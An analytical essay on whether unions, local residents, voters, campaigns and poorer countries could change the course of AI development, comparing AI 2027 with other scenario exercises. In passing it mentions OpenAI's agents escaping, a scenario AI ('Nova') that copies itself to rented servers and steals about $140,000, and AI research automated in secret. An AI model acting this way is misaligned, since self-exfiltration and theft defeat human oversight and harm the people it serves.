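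The permit pause therefore lasted less than four months. It changed state policy and probably delayed some construction, but public anger was at most one reason for it. Texans may have punished Abbott for allowing too many data centres, for pausing them, or for something else. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found limited evidence that positions on data centres consistently decide elections.

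New York went further, with the first statewide moratorium on new very large, or "hyperscale", data centres. Elsewhere, local governments have started to act before anyone proposes a project. Santa Fe County in New Mexico stopped new data centre construction for 18 months, and Independence County in Arkansas did so until 2031, citing its limited water supply.

### Where do rejected data centres go?

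The trackers generally count cancellations without recording whether the developer builds elsewhere, so the evidence on relocation comes from individual cases. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and promised to look for another site in the region. Three months later the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centres. These may not be replacements for the Caledonia project, but Microsoft could clearly still get approval to build nearby.

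Some towns expect data centre developers in neighbouring towns to come to them next. When Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, nearby Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres.

In the first half of 2026 Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the industry's centre, in data-centre construction. The dates don't fit very well with the idea that Virginia's residents caused this shift. Loudoun County, which has the state's largest cluster, voted to pause new applications only in September, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Cheaper land or quicker power connections could explain the shift just as well as local politics.

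A campaign in Memphis is more relevant to frontier AI because it concerned a site where frontier AI was being trained. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus supercomputer there in about four months, less time than a permit dispute usually takes. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods campaigned against pollution from its gas turbines. In July 2025 the county still gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, and the company installed turbines for its next site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The campaign brought the turbines more scrutiny but didn't stop the training.

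### Google's data centre in Santiago

Residents in Chile had more success against one data centre, although it took them years. In February 2020 Google received an environmental permit for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. The company planned to cool the servers with up to 169 litres of water a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day, in a region that had been in drought for a decade. A residents' group called MOSACAT campaigned against the plan.

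In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and required a reassessment of how climate change would affect the aquifer under the city. That September, Google announced that it would restart the approval process with an air-cooled design. The residents had therefore delayed the project by more than four years and changed its technology. Air cooling saves water but generally uses more electricity, so some of the environmental harm moves to where the power is generated.

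Chile's government still wanted data centres, and in December 2024 it published a plan to attract more of them and guide them to suitable places. There is no sign that the dispute slowed frontier AI. The site was small by current standards. The American projects that Relae counted in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $4 billion, 20 times as much as the Chilean site.

Something similar happened in Uruguay, where Google had planned to use 7.6 million litres of water a day at a site in Canelones. The plan became controversial during the drought of 2023, when Montevideo's tap water turned salty. Google switched to air cooling and began construction in 2024. In both countries the public influenced how Google would build, and in Uruguay this made it easier for the project to go ahead.

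### Marches and campaigns for a pause

Campaigns to stop frontier AI itself have drawn much smaller crowds. The campaign group PauseAI brought about 60 people to a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. In February 2026 a few hundred people marched past the offices of AI companies in the same part of London. Both protests were far smaller than the march of 10,000 people in Washington that *AI 2027* depicts in late 2026.

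Petitions attract more people because signing takes a minute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies carried on. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Over 100,000 people signed this statement, including figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but it didn't produce a ban.

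Small groups can still reach politicians. Two months after its London protest, PauseAI published a letter in which about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise on AI safety. Like the protest, the letter expressed an opinion, but its signatories can question ministers and vote on laws.

Broader coalitions have affected national policy at least once. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on American states enforcing their own AI laws. Child-safety groups, unions, religious organisations and state officials of both parties objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Senators also had other reasons, including protecting their own states' powers. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The campaigners had preserved one way to regulate AI, but this did not by itself reduce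 anyone's computing capacity.

Years of campaigning may also have made it easier for the heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown in September 2026, though the escape of OpenAI's agents is a more obvious explanation for the timing.

### The Pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV has a far larger audience than any of these campaigns. Soon after his election in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity and labour. He devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

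In October he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He thinks many of the right ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions to apply them, especially international ones.

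The Pope's argument that humans should make the important decisions is different from a call for a pause, because a company could build superintelligence as fast as it liked and still claim that humans made those decisions. But his argument would count against a government that handed them over, as governments do at the end of *AI 2040: Plan A*.

No government or AI company is known to have changed a decision because of the encyclical. Any influence would probably come gradually through schools, bishops and Catholic politicians. Most of the world's roughly 1.4 billion Catholics live outside Europe and North America, so the Church can raise the subject with people in Brazil or the Philippines who will never read an AGI scenario.

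### Do people think AI is the most important problem?

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll published in early October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, as Bull reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

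These numbers are much higher than the 20 percent in *AI 2027*, but that figure is the share of Americans who name AI as the country's *most important* problem. Someone can say they fear for humanity's survival when a pollster asks about AI, yet name rent or immigration when asked to choose one problem without a list.

Gallup has asked Americans that open question for decades. Through 2025, answers about technology of any kind usually made up about 1 percent or less. Those figures predate the events of 2026, and concern may have grown a lot since. In the scenario, the jump to 20 percent comes after a memo about a dangerous AI leaks in October 2027, so a much lower figure in 2026 wouldn't contradict it. But 73 percent concern about human survival isn't evidence that Americans are already as alarmed as the scenario describes.

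Opposition to data centres seems stronger than a general worry. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report, found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their area, and 48 percent were strongly opposed. In Ohio, 71 percent wanted a temporary ban on new construction. Residents can also oppose a local data centre at a council meeting or vote on a ban, whereas no public vote has been held on a training run.

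### Too scattered to matter?

Local opposition may be too small and scattered to affect frontier AI. The Week's *The data center backlash* argues that a halt to construction is unlikely because too many officials want a share of the money, and projects that six big technology companies will spend about $1 trillion on data centres in 2027. A company needs only a few huge sites to train its best models, and it can choose among thousands of towns. According to Uko, President Trump has dismissed the communities that object as wanting to be "backwards and poor".

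The other reading is that opponents have already changed what politicians and companies do. Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Ohio's Republican governor paused tax breaks for AI facilities after a report found that the breaks had cost the state nearly $1.6 billion in a year. The planning website that published McLaren's article also reported that some leading House Democrats wanted a national moratorium. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay the full cost of the electricity its data centres use and to stop asking for local property-tax breaks. In March it and several rivals joined a White House pledge to protect households from higher bills.

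The evidence for this second reading is good on politics, but most of these measures make data centres more expensive or more acceptable to their neighbours without reducing their number. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from AI will pay a higher electricity bill if that gets the data centre finished.

The record construction of early 2026 is weaker evidence for the first reading than it looks, because developers had won approval for most of those buildings before the opposition became so strong. A large project refused in 2026 would typically have opened around 2028, so nobody would notice the missing capacity until then. If refusals continue to double each year, they could become a serious constraint, particularly if New York's moratorium spreads to states with more data centres. But if companies find other sites within a few months, the effect on frontier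 AI could stay too small to measure.

Greater public influence would not always slow AI development. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, while people in Western countries were among the most worried. Patients may want new drugs sooner, and a town that has lost its factory may want the tax revenue from a data centre. Many governments in the Global South have asked for more computing power. If voters in those countries had more say over AI development, some would probably demand faster progress.

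## What changes when unions, civil society and other governments help to write scenarios?

A union negotiator knows how long a strike ballot takes, and an official in Accra has some idea what Ghana would do if the US cut off its access to AI models, while a forecaster in California has to guess both. Some organisations have invited unions, campaigners and officials to work on AI scenarios, but usually after someone else had decided how fast AI would improve in the scenarios.

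### How five people wrote AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, Lifland specialised in forecasting AI capabilities, Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree with a focus on hardware. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

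*AI 2027* credits about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The project's team page instead reports hundreds of reviewers and "more than a dozen" exercises. It names about 80 of the reviewers but doesn't give their jobs, so the list doesn't show whether any were union officials or ministers from poorer countries. The best-known reviewers named, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, research AI or write about it.

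A tabletop exercise is a role-playing game in which each player acts for a company, a government or another party. The AI Futures Project version lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins at the point in the scenario, April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it.

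Starting in April 2027 limits what some players could do. The data centres are already running by then, so somebody playing an electricians' union or a town council has missed the best chance to act. The project chose that date because it considers it the last point in the story that is anywhere close to a robust prediction, and because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then. Most games end with superintelligence, which is less surprising given how close to it they start.

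Outsiders can also challenge the scenario afterwards. The project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative and at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast. A data workers' association could enter, but it would have to write a plausible account of AI research as well as of its own members.

### Forty-six people and two ready-made futures

On 29 and 30 July 2026, union representatives and AI company staff worked on scenarios together in Washington. The hosts were Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with unions and campaign groups, and the Windfall Trust, which focuses on sharing the wealth that AI creates. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, about a third of the 46 participants came from industry and most of the others from unions or civil society, with several guests from international and development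 bodies.

The participants received two futures for 2030, which Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* had outlined before the workshop:

- In "Slow", AI keeps improving at a decreasing rate and mainly affects office work. More people have unstable incomes or too few hours, but unemployment doesn't rise enough to make governments respond.
- In "Fast", AI improves more quickly than it does now, and robots improve too. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to people who own assets before governments can adapt their taxes and benefits.

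Both futures include assumptions about politics as well as technology. In "Slow," governments don't notice the problem, and in "Fast," they can't keep up with it. Neither outline includes a strike, an election or a lawsuit.

The Windfall Trust developed the scenario analysis with Partnership on AI, whose Labor and Economy Steering Committee advised on it. Three of the committee's 19 members come from unions: UNI Global Union, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the National Education Association, which represents American teachers. Two work for African research organisations, and four for Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Union leaders therefore had a chance to influence the scenarios before the workshop, although the published accounts contain no example of a change they made.

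The scenarios' assumptions about the pace of AI came partly from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), written for that group of mostly rich countries. It thanks nine outside experts by name, eight of them at universities, including one in Chile.

Participants worked backward from the two futures to what governments and employers should start doing in 2026, a method called backcasting. They began with a list of draft recommendations, revised it in small groups and voted on the most promising ideas. One track discussed the United States and the other the rest of the world.

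Participants in the American track favoured taxing wealth from AI but did not agree on a mechanism. They also favoured extending collective bargaining, and suggested doing so through new federal law, agreements in which employers promise not to oppose a union, or state experiments with industry-wide bargaining. They wanted more generous unemployment insurance and training through community colleges and apprenticeships. In case the "Fast" scenario left no time to build new institutions, they proposed expanding Medicare and Social Security into services that don't depend on having a job.

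In the global track, participants gave more support to open models trained on local data and in local languages. They wanted governments to require worker protections when buying AI, and workers to have a voice in how companies develop and use it. They also asked for better worldwide data on how AI was affecting jobs.

Participants disagreed about several things that would affect how a crisis unfolded. Some groups wanted benefits to expand automatically once a warning indicator reached a set level. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. Participants in the global track were wary of paying for reforms with loans, because many countries already have heavy debts. American participants generally wanted training in both futures, while global participants tended to consider it useful in "Slow" and preferred public investment and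 social protection in "Fast".

Industry participants were a minority at the workshop, but the group did not support every proposal to slow AI down. In the global track, the strongest resistance was to pausing AI agents already in use while their effects were reviewed. Participants thought it made more sense to deal with the risks before release. Some people in the American track also opposed government stakes in leading AI companies, although ownership might outlast workers' ability to strike. Because of the workshop's confidentiality rule, readers can't tell whether company staff or union officials raised these objections.

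Many participants left worried that their proposals might be too small for the "Fast" future. The worry seems sensible, since community colleges would struggle to retrain people for jobs that AI could also do by the time they graduated.

### Who acts in the Centre for Future Generations scenarios?

Unlike the workshop in Washington, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes choices by governments and companies year by year. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI automates its own research and improves rapidly or progresses more gradually, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario then splits into two endings, making ten futures in all.

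The Centre for Future Generations consulted about 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and deliberately excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The civil society participants were mostly from think tanks and research groups. The named affiliations include RAND, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, but no union and no institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The Centre acknowledges that some perspectives may be under-represented and that the feedback took a lot of time. A small union or an understaffed ministry would find it harder than a research group to spare that time.

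The team first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Expert reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry between blocs, so the team wrote an ending for each possibility. Consultation can evidently change the course of events in a scenario if the organisers are still willing to rewrite it.

Europe has a much bigger part in "Big AI" than in *AI 2027*. In one ending, the EU requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company succeeds in selling AI to governments and regulated industries. Both events give customers more alternatives to the American companies, so Europe helps decide the outcome. In the other ending, the EU refuses to weaken its rules, and American companies begin pausing their operations there. Europe suffers while the American economy grows faster.

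The Centre is European, which probably explains Europe's prominence better than the consultation does. Four researchers at the Centre wrote the scenarios, and most of the experts they consulted work in the United States, Canada or Britain.

The public's influence varies between scenarios. In "Diplomacy", an AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. The scenario assumes that public concern drives governments to act, and the US president, following his political instincts, asks companies to pause further releases. In "Arms race", people in several countries demonstrate for transparency, with little effect. The same team wrote both scenarios with the same advisers, so the difference comes from their premises.

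In "Diplomacy", millions of people also become "AI-refusers", who support businesses with human-only service and begin to influence European policy debates. But a company takes the next big step by asking the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain capability. The refusers gain influence from that announcement, although they didn't cause it.

Poorer countries do best in the ending called "Licensed utopia", in which the US, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty requiring companies to have licences for advanced AI. A supermajority of members must agree each year to raise the limit on capabilities. Licensed companies pay a 25 percent AI tax, and the members divide the revenue by a formula that accounts for population and development needs. This gives members a clearer right than most countries get in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where a country's weight depends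 on its bargaining power. However, "Licensed utopia" doesn't show how Nigeria or Bangladesh votes, or whether poorer members ever oppose richer ones.

In "Arms race", India joins Britain in trying to get the US and China to negotiate. The US will not agree to a pause without reliable verification. In one ending, China invades Taiwan a month later, and the invasion would have happened even if India had done nothing.

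### Four futures from an African project

*The future of AI in Africa* gives Africans most of the important choices. Professor Geci Karuri-Sebina led the project with four young researchers from different regions of the continent: Iman Bashir, Fisayo Oyewale, Shem Omasire and Gideon Olanrewaju. Their summary, Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues (2024), in *The future of AI in Africa*, presents four scenarios with a 25-year view:

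- In "Another Green World", rural communities set up technology hubs and cooperatives, and become leaders in innovation.
- "Centre of the Pendulum" takes place in 2050. People who favour communal values argue with people who want more individual freedom about what it means to be African, and technology companies exploit the dispute to sell their products.
- In "Playing the Power Tune", a group of elite and concerned citizens designs a game through which people make collective decisions about data and AI.
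- In "From Africa, With Africa and for Africa", local experts build AI around African traditions and export it.

The project was not wholly African. Canada's development research agency and Sweden's aid agency supported it, and the London-based School of International Futures says in *Envisioning AI futures in Africa* that it led the work. Foreign funders may have influenced the subject or the format, but there is no sign that they chose the plots.

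The team reviewed earlier research, looked for emerging trends and held virtual workshops in the second half of 2022, followed by a meeting in Dakar. Fifteen organisations from an African AI programme then used the scenarios to agree on a future they wanted, and worked backward to identify the steps needed to reach it. The resulting roadmap covers 2024 to 2035 and led to recommendations on electricity, internet access, skills, control of data and new public institutions.

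Two of the four stories here would have no plot without the choices of rural communities and citizens, so both groups easily pass the deletion test. But the stories are recommendations about what Africans might want, and Karuri-Sebina and colleagues call the work normative. The summary doesn't explain how villages would pay for computing power or what foreign companies would do when they lost customers.

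The scenarios also start from narrow AI, which performs specific tasks in fields such as farming or medicine, and leave general AI to some later time. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2022, but the leading systems of 2026 already work across many fields. It is believable that a village cooperative would adapt a crop-disease model over ten years, but harder to know what it would do if a foreign system could outperform all its experts within two.

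| | *AI 2027* | Centre for Future Generations | Partnership on AI | Karuri-Sebina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Four forecasters and a writer | Four think-tank researchers | Windfall Trust with Partnership on AI | A professor and four young African researchers, with the School of International Futures |
| Participants | Tabletop players and at least 100 reviewers | About 20 experts, none directly from industry | 46 people from companies, unions, civil society and international bodies | 15 organisations in an African AI programme |
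| Time horizon | 2025 to about 2030 | 2025 to as late as 2032 | 2030 | About 2050 |
| Assumed pace of AI | Very fast | From a plateau to superintelligence | One slow future, one fast | Narrow AI |
| Decision-makers | AI companies, the US, China, the AIs | AI companies, the US, China; the EU in some futures | Governments and employers, in the recommendations | Rural communities, citizens, African developers |
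| Outcomes measured | AI progress and who controls it | Training compute and automation of AI research, with graphs | Jobs, hours, incomes and who gets the gains | Identity, inclusion and local control, without figures |

The last row affects who seems important. The Centre for Future Generations produced numerical estimates for only two things, the size of the largest training run and how far AI can automate AI research, though it plans to add others. If a union doubled redundancy pay, neither graph would show the effect, though it would matter a great deal in a scenario that measured household income.

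### Did wider participation change the story?

Wider participation probably changed the recommendations. Like the Washington workshop, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) considers jobs in 2030 and looks for steps worth taking in any future. It draws on conversations with chief strategy officers and experts, and advises businesses to start small, build fast and scale what works, and to invest in teams of people and AI agents. The Washington group asked for collective bargaining and taxes on AI wealth. But the Forum was advising businesses, so its advice might have been much the same even if union officials had taken part.

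There is less evidence that wider participation changed the scenario events leading to those recommendations. In Washington the organisers set the pace of AI, the job losses and the year, and participants discussed how to respond. That is a sensible use of two days if the aim is to find policies that work in more than one future, but it meant participants could not change the "Fast" scenario by describing a strike that slowed AI down.

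Scenario writers could still use these disputes to write a different story. If governments reform benefits only after a crisis, a scenario writer should put the reform after the crisis. If indebted countries refuse loans, a plan that relies on lending will fail there. These are causal claims, and people who negotiate with governments may judge them better than an AI researcher can. They would change the economic and political parts of a scenario more than its account of AI research.

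Participants can also change what an exercise is about. In Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), people received a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. They arrived with ideas about unemployment insurance and basic income, but by the end they were asking what human participation in the economy is for, even though the scenario's assumptions about AI progress had not changed.

Ordinary people sometimes contribute to scenarios by answering surveys. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled three paths for the American economy and asked US adults what they expected. The median answers fit the middle path, in which GDP is 8 percent higher by 2030 and employment in cognitive work is 4 percent lower. This gives the public some influence over which path readers take seriously. But asking people what they expect doesn't show what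 they would do if they lost their jobs, for example whether they would strike or vote for a ban.

Governments other than those of the United States and China have produced scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five futures, in which AI progress slows, continues or accelerates sharply. It treats as uncertain whether countries will cooperate and whether AI will replace workers or help them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Both countries are rich American allies, so their involvement reveals little about what Kenya or Indonesia would add.

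### Why the comparison can't settle it

The African scenarios give ordinary people far more power than *AI 2027* does, but this may not be because of who wrote them. They also cover 25 years instead of about five, assume weaker AI and describe what people want instead of what will probably happen. Any of these differences could explain the gap. If the group in Dakar had been given a superhuman coder and a two-year timeline to write about, it might have given villages no influence either. *AI 2027* might likewise have given voters a larger role if it had been about 2050.

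The closest available comparison with the Washington workshop is a meeting held in Boston in October 2024 and described in *Conference report Threshold 2030*. Thirty economists, policy experts and forecasters received three versions of AI progress to 2030, and the list of organisations represented includes no union. Both groups looked ahead to 2030, and in both cases the organisers fixed the pace of AI progress. But the Boston group had to estimate economic effects, while the Washington group, which met almost two years later, had to recommend policies.

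The exercises aren't independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, and one of the Centre's co-authors, Daan Juijn, reviewed *AI 2027*. The economist Anton Korinek also reviewed *AI 2027*, sits on the Partnership on AI committee and led the study of the American economy. People who advise one another may share assumptions, so similar results from two exercises are weaker evidence than they seem.

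### How to test it

A controlled exercise would vary only who takes part. The AI Futures Project's game is a good basis because it is short and many groups can start from the same position. It would need to start earlier, say when a company announces a new data centre, so that workers and residents have time to act.

Suppose 60 groups of ten play the scenario exercise in three versions. In the standard version, AI and policy experts play the companies, the US, China and the AIs. In the expanded version, the experts also play a union, a residents' campaign and the governments of Kenya and Indonesia. The third version has the same parts as the expanded one, but union officials, campaigners and civil servants from the two countries play the added ones.

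The design separates the effect of adding characters from the effect of what real officials and other guests know or how they bargain, which critics often combine. The first is the difference between the standard and expanded versions, and the second is the difference between the expanded version and the one with real officials. The organisers would randomly assign experts to groups, and randomly choose which sessions the union officials and other guests attend. Half the groups in each version would play with fast AI progress and half with slow.

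Whoever runs each game has a lot of power over the result, because they decide, for example, whether a dock strike announced by a player makes chips arrive late. The organisers should therefore write rules for common actions in advance, with experts from both AI companies and unions, and rotate the people who apply them. Afterwards, readers who don't know which version produced a story would apply the deletion test and record which group, if any, delayed a training run and when superintelligence arrived.

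Even an experiment with 600 players would detect only large effects. If a training run were delayed in 4 of the 20 standard games and 12 of the 20 games with real officials, the difference would probably not be due to chance. If it were delayed in 4 and 6, chance could easily explain the difference.

The result would show whether participation changes the stories people produce, but not whether those stories are more accurate. To test accuracy, each group could also forecast events in the following year, such as whether a strike will delay a chip factory or another state will stop approving data centres. At the end of the year, the organisers could compare the forecasts with what happened.

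## Would including these groups change the predicted course of events or only the cast?

Adding unions, voters and poorer countries to a scenario such as *AI 2027* would change its events only if these groups could stop, delay or redirect something. Whether they could depends on how much AI developers need from other people, and for how long. No controlled exercise has settled the question.

### The case that the omission is a correct prediction

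When the crucial choices come up in *AI 2027*, outsiders have little they could withhold to influence them. A few organisations own most of the computing capacity. Under a White House plan, the government could use the Defense Production Act to transfer other companies' data centres to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's compute would rise from 20 to 50 percent.

OpenBrain also automates its research in secret. A staff walkout would hurt the company less each month, and people outside can't object to a system they have never heard of. The public learns about Agent-4 in October 2027, and superintelligence arrives in December in the race ending. In those two months, Congress could issue subpoenas but could hardly pass a major law, and two rival governments couldn't negotiate and verify a treaty. Scott Alexander argues in *Introducing Plan A* that even a nimble and competent government would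 struggle to respond if the whole change took a year or two.

OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 until the team can do more tests. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear giving China the lead because DeepCent is only two months behind. Real AI companies face the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would gain ground. Axios quoted Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, warning that governments might tolerate catastrophic risks for the same reason.

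These obstacles are much harder to overcome together than separately. An outsider has to find out about the system, act before a newer one replaces it, and stop more than one developer. In the scenario, even OpenBrain's American competitors fail. They have money and technical knowledge, but when they lobby for immediate regulation in July 2027, OpenBrain already has the president's support. A data workers' association would probably do no better at slowing OpenBrain down.

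### The case that it is a mistake

Developers still need power, sites, staff, money and political consent, and other people can withhold all of these. In AI 2027, OpenBrain needs six gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2026 and has about $200 billion worth of computing equipment in use. Other people have to connect the power, approve the buildings and lend or invest the money.

Automation makes some of these needs more pressing. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they don't have enough compute for their experiments. Once research labour is this abundant, chips and electricity are the scarce inputs, and the people who supply them should gain bargaining power just as OpenBrain's own researchers lose it.

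The effect of financial pressure is harder to assess. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to the AI build-out. A loss of investor confidence could stop construction faster than any protest could. But a fall in share prices would also hurt millions of savers, so governments have a strong reason to protect the industry.

On political consent, the companies themselves have weakened the case for leaving outsiders out. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint across the field. If no company can safely stop by itself, a decision to slow down has to involve others, and it matters a great deal who can influence governments.

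The prediction that voters and workers will be powerless may also be less reliable than the forecast's predictions about technology, because it is a prediction about society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its technical predictions eerily accurate but think its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong way. They report that Kokotajlo conceded the second point. This suggests wider error bars on the new forecast's social predictions, though one old forecast doesn't show that they are wrong.

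Both cases can be right, but about different years. In late 2025, OpenBrain is already building the data centres it will rely on later. A town that refuses a permit in October 2027 can't affect that month's crisis, because the chips are already running somewhere else. The best time to refuse would have been a year or two earlier, when the danger seemed remote and the town was mainly worried about its water. Leaving out towns and unions is therefore much easier to defend in the chapters about autumn 2027 than in those about 2025 and 2026.

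### Four conditions for changing events

A group can change the course of AI development if it meets four conditions:

- It has leverage.
- It can act in time.
- Its members can coordinate.
- Developers can't easily bypass it.

A group must meet all four conditions, because leverage is useless to people who can't agree on when to use it, and organisation doesn't help a group that a company can quickly replace. The table applies the conditions to the groups discussed so far. Its entries are judgements based on each group's record up to late 2026.

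| Group | What it could withhold | Can it act in time? | Can it coordinate? | Can developers bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Skills and inside knowledge | Yes, within days | Yes, though so far mostly to defend a leader or sign letters | Not yet, but increasingly as AI does the research |
| Data workers | Ratings and recordings | Yes, within days | Barely, across many suppliers and countries | Easily, through other suppliers or machine-generated data |
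| Builders and electricians | Construction and power connections | Yes, until a site is finished | Yes where they have unions, but they have little motive | Sometimes, by building elsewhere |
| Unionised workers in other industries | Labour, and acceptance of AI at work | Within months | Yes | Easily, since AI companies don't depend on any one industry |
| Local residents | Permits and tax breaks | Only before construction | Well within a town, poorly between towns | Usually, while other towns have land and power |
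| National voters | Political consent | At elections, or sooner after a scandal | Only if parties or campaigns turn anger into a demand | By secrecy or emergency powers |
| Campaigns and churches | Support for politicians and companies | Over years | Yes | Easily, unless they move voters or officials |
| Taiwan and other makers of advanced chips and equipment | Chips and the machines that make them | Within weeks | Yes, because there are few of them | Not for years |
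| Countries with scarce minerals or large markets | Exports and customers | Within days or weeks | Rarely | Partly, through stockpiles and other suppliers |
| Other Global South governments | UN votes and cooperation | Over months or years | Yes, at the UN | Easily, since UN majorities can't bind the US or China |

Taiwan comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Using its leverage would be an enormous risk, since it relies on American protection from China. But a forecast in which its government never makes a choice leaves out a possible turning point.

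Most of the other groups fail at least one condition, but they can make up for each other's weaknesses. Employees know what is happening inside a company but have no authority to stop it, while voters and legislators have some authority but lack that knowledge. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo briefly brings that knowledge and authority together, the only time outsiders come close to determining what happens next. A writer who assesses each group separately will miss such combinations.

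### Illustration: ten people vote on slowing down

A simple calculation illustrates how much difference outside pressure could make to a committee like the one in *AI 2027*. The probabilities are invented.

Suppose ten members vote independently, each is equally likely to vote either way, and six votes are needed to slow down. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of votes, 386 contain at least six for slowing down, so the chance of a slowdown is about 38 percent. It is below half because OpenBrain carries on if the vote is tied 5–5.

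Now suppose public anger raises each of the ten members' probability of voting to slow down from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of a slowdown rises to about 63 percent. A modest shift in each member's vote can therefore make a slowdown much more likely.

The alternative is to add somebody to the cast. If a union official who will certainly vote to slow down replaces one of the ten, at least five of the other nine must agree. If each has a 0.5 probability of agreeing, the chance of a slowdown is exactly 50 percent. With two such officials it is about 64 percent, slightly higher than with public pressure. If the officials may speak but not vote, and persuade nobody, it stays at 38 percent.

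Real committee members don't vote independently. They hear the same briefings, fear the same rival and talk to one another beforehand, and several may work for the same boss. Suppose the five company members always vote together, the five government members do too, and each bloc decides independently of the other. Getting six votes then requires both blocs. The chance of that is 25 percent if each bloc has a 50 percent chance of voting in favor, and 36 percent if each has a 60 percent chance. If all ten members instead follow the president, the same shift raises the chance from 50 to 60 percent. In both cases, the same public pressure has less than half the effect it would have if members voted independently, and campaigners would do better to concentrate on whoever leads each bloc.

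Shared influences can also help a campaign, since a frightening leak may sway everybody at once. But none of these calculations shows that a protest would raise anyone's probability by ten points. A protest might even make some members more determined to continue.

### Illustration: the leader loses six months

Some groups can interrupt the supply of power, chips or labour. Suppose the leading developer is 12 months from AGI, its only rival is 14 months away, and a strike or power shortage stops the leader completely for six months. The two-month gap is taken from *AI 2027*, but the other numbers are again invented.

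| | Leader reaches AGI | Rival reaches AGI | First AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | Month 12 | Month 14 | Month 12 |
| Only the leader stops | Month 18 | Month 14 | Month 14 |
| The leader stops, and the rival works at half speed meanwhile | Month 18 | Month 17 | Month 17 |
| Both stop | Month 18 | Month 20 | Month 18 |

If a six-month strike stops only the leader, and the leader is two months ahead of its rival, AGI arrives two months later than it would have. However long the strike lasts, it can't delay the first AGI by more than the leader's original advantage, provided the rival carries on as before. The strike has a larger effect on who builds AGI first. The rival now gets there four months before the leader, and if it takes fewer precautions, the strikers may have made the world less safe.

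The third row covers a rival that depends on the leader's work. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model and many research secrets from OpenBrain, and it would have less to steal if OpenBrain stopped. A one-sided delay might then postpone AGI by several months. The length of the postponement would depend on how much the rival relied on copying, which outsiders can hardly measure.

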